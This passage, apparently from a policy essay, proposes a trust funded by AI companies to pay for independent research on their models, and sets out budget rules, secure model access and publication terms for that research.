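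If five AI companies each paid five years of $2 million annual contributions into such a trust up front, it would start with $50 million. A company that left in the second year couldn't reduce the trust's $10 million annual budget until the sixth. A company's leverage would return as the money ran down, so each would need to add another $2 million every year, which a law could require.

Researchers need access to models as well as money, and companies that can't choose the projects may be less willing to let researchers study their unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie would give assessors secure environments where they could test a model without being able to copy it. Before the panel chose any projects, a law or a contract with the fund could set the terms of access, including which models researchers could study, how many queries they could run and how quickly the company had to respond.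 The company could ask researchers to remove details that would help an attacker, but an independent referee would decide, and the company couldn't delay publication for any other reason.

These terms would prevent the more obvious obstruction, but they wouldn't make a company's engineers volunteer that a team was testing the wrong version of a model, or that the company had already answered the team's question in an old internal experiment. The fund could pay for some of the engineers' time and require companies to disclose earlier tests on the same subject. Even so, a company that had chosen the project itself would probably be more forthcoming.
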